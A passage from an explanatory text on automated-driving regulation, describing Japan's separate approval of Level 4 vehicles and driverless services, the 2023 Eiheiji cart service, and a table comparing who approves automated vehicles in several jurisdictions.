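Japan, like Germany, approves the vehicle and the service separately. The transport ministry approves the vehicle together with its ODD, which Japanese law calls "running environment conditions". Since April 2023, a company that wants to run a Level 4 service with no driver has also needed a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the police. The company must submit an operating plan and appoint a supervisor, who may work remotely. The commission asks the local mayors for their opinions. Tests with a driver ready to take over generally need no special permit, while remotely supervised tests do.

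The first such service began in Eiheiji in May 2023, with small carts travelling at 12 km/h along a former railway line. Their permitted conditions exclude night, ice, dense fog, and rain or snow too heavy for the cart to detect pedestrians. The rain and snow limit is nearly as circular as the weather clause in the Drive Pilot permit, but at 12 km/h a cart that detects a problem late can still stop within a few metres.

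### Who decides, and when

| Place | Who decides | Main evidence | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | The approval authority in any one member country | Company audit, safety case, simulation, track and road tests | Before sale, from January 2027 if too few countries object |
| European Union | A national approval authority | ODD, safety concept, tests in three kinds of situation | Before sale, with 1,500 a year of each type under the small-series scheme |
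| Germany | The KBA for the vehicle, the federal state for the streets | Technical file for the vehicle; suitability of the area | Before driverless operation |
| United Kingdom | The transport secretary; local licensing authorities for taxi-like pilots | Careful and competent driving; a responsible company | Pilots from 2026, full system planned for late 2027 |
| China | Cities and provinces for tests, ministries for vehicle models | Test record, design conditions, safety staff | Road test, demonstration, then limited national approval |
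| Japan | The transport ministry for the vehicle, the prefecture's commission for the service | Running conditions; operating plan and supervisor | Before driverless service |
| United States | The maker for equipment; states for operation | Self-certification; from a short statement to a safety case, depending on the state | Equipment before sale; permits before operation, where states require them |
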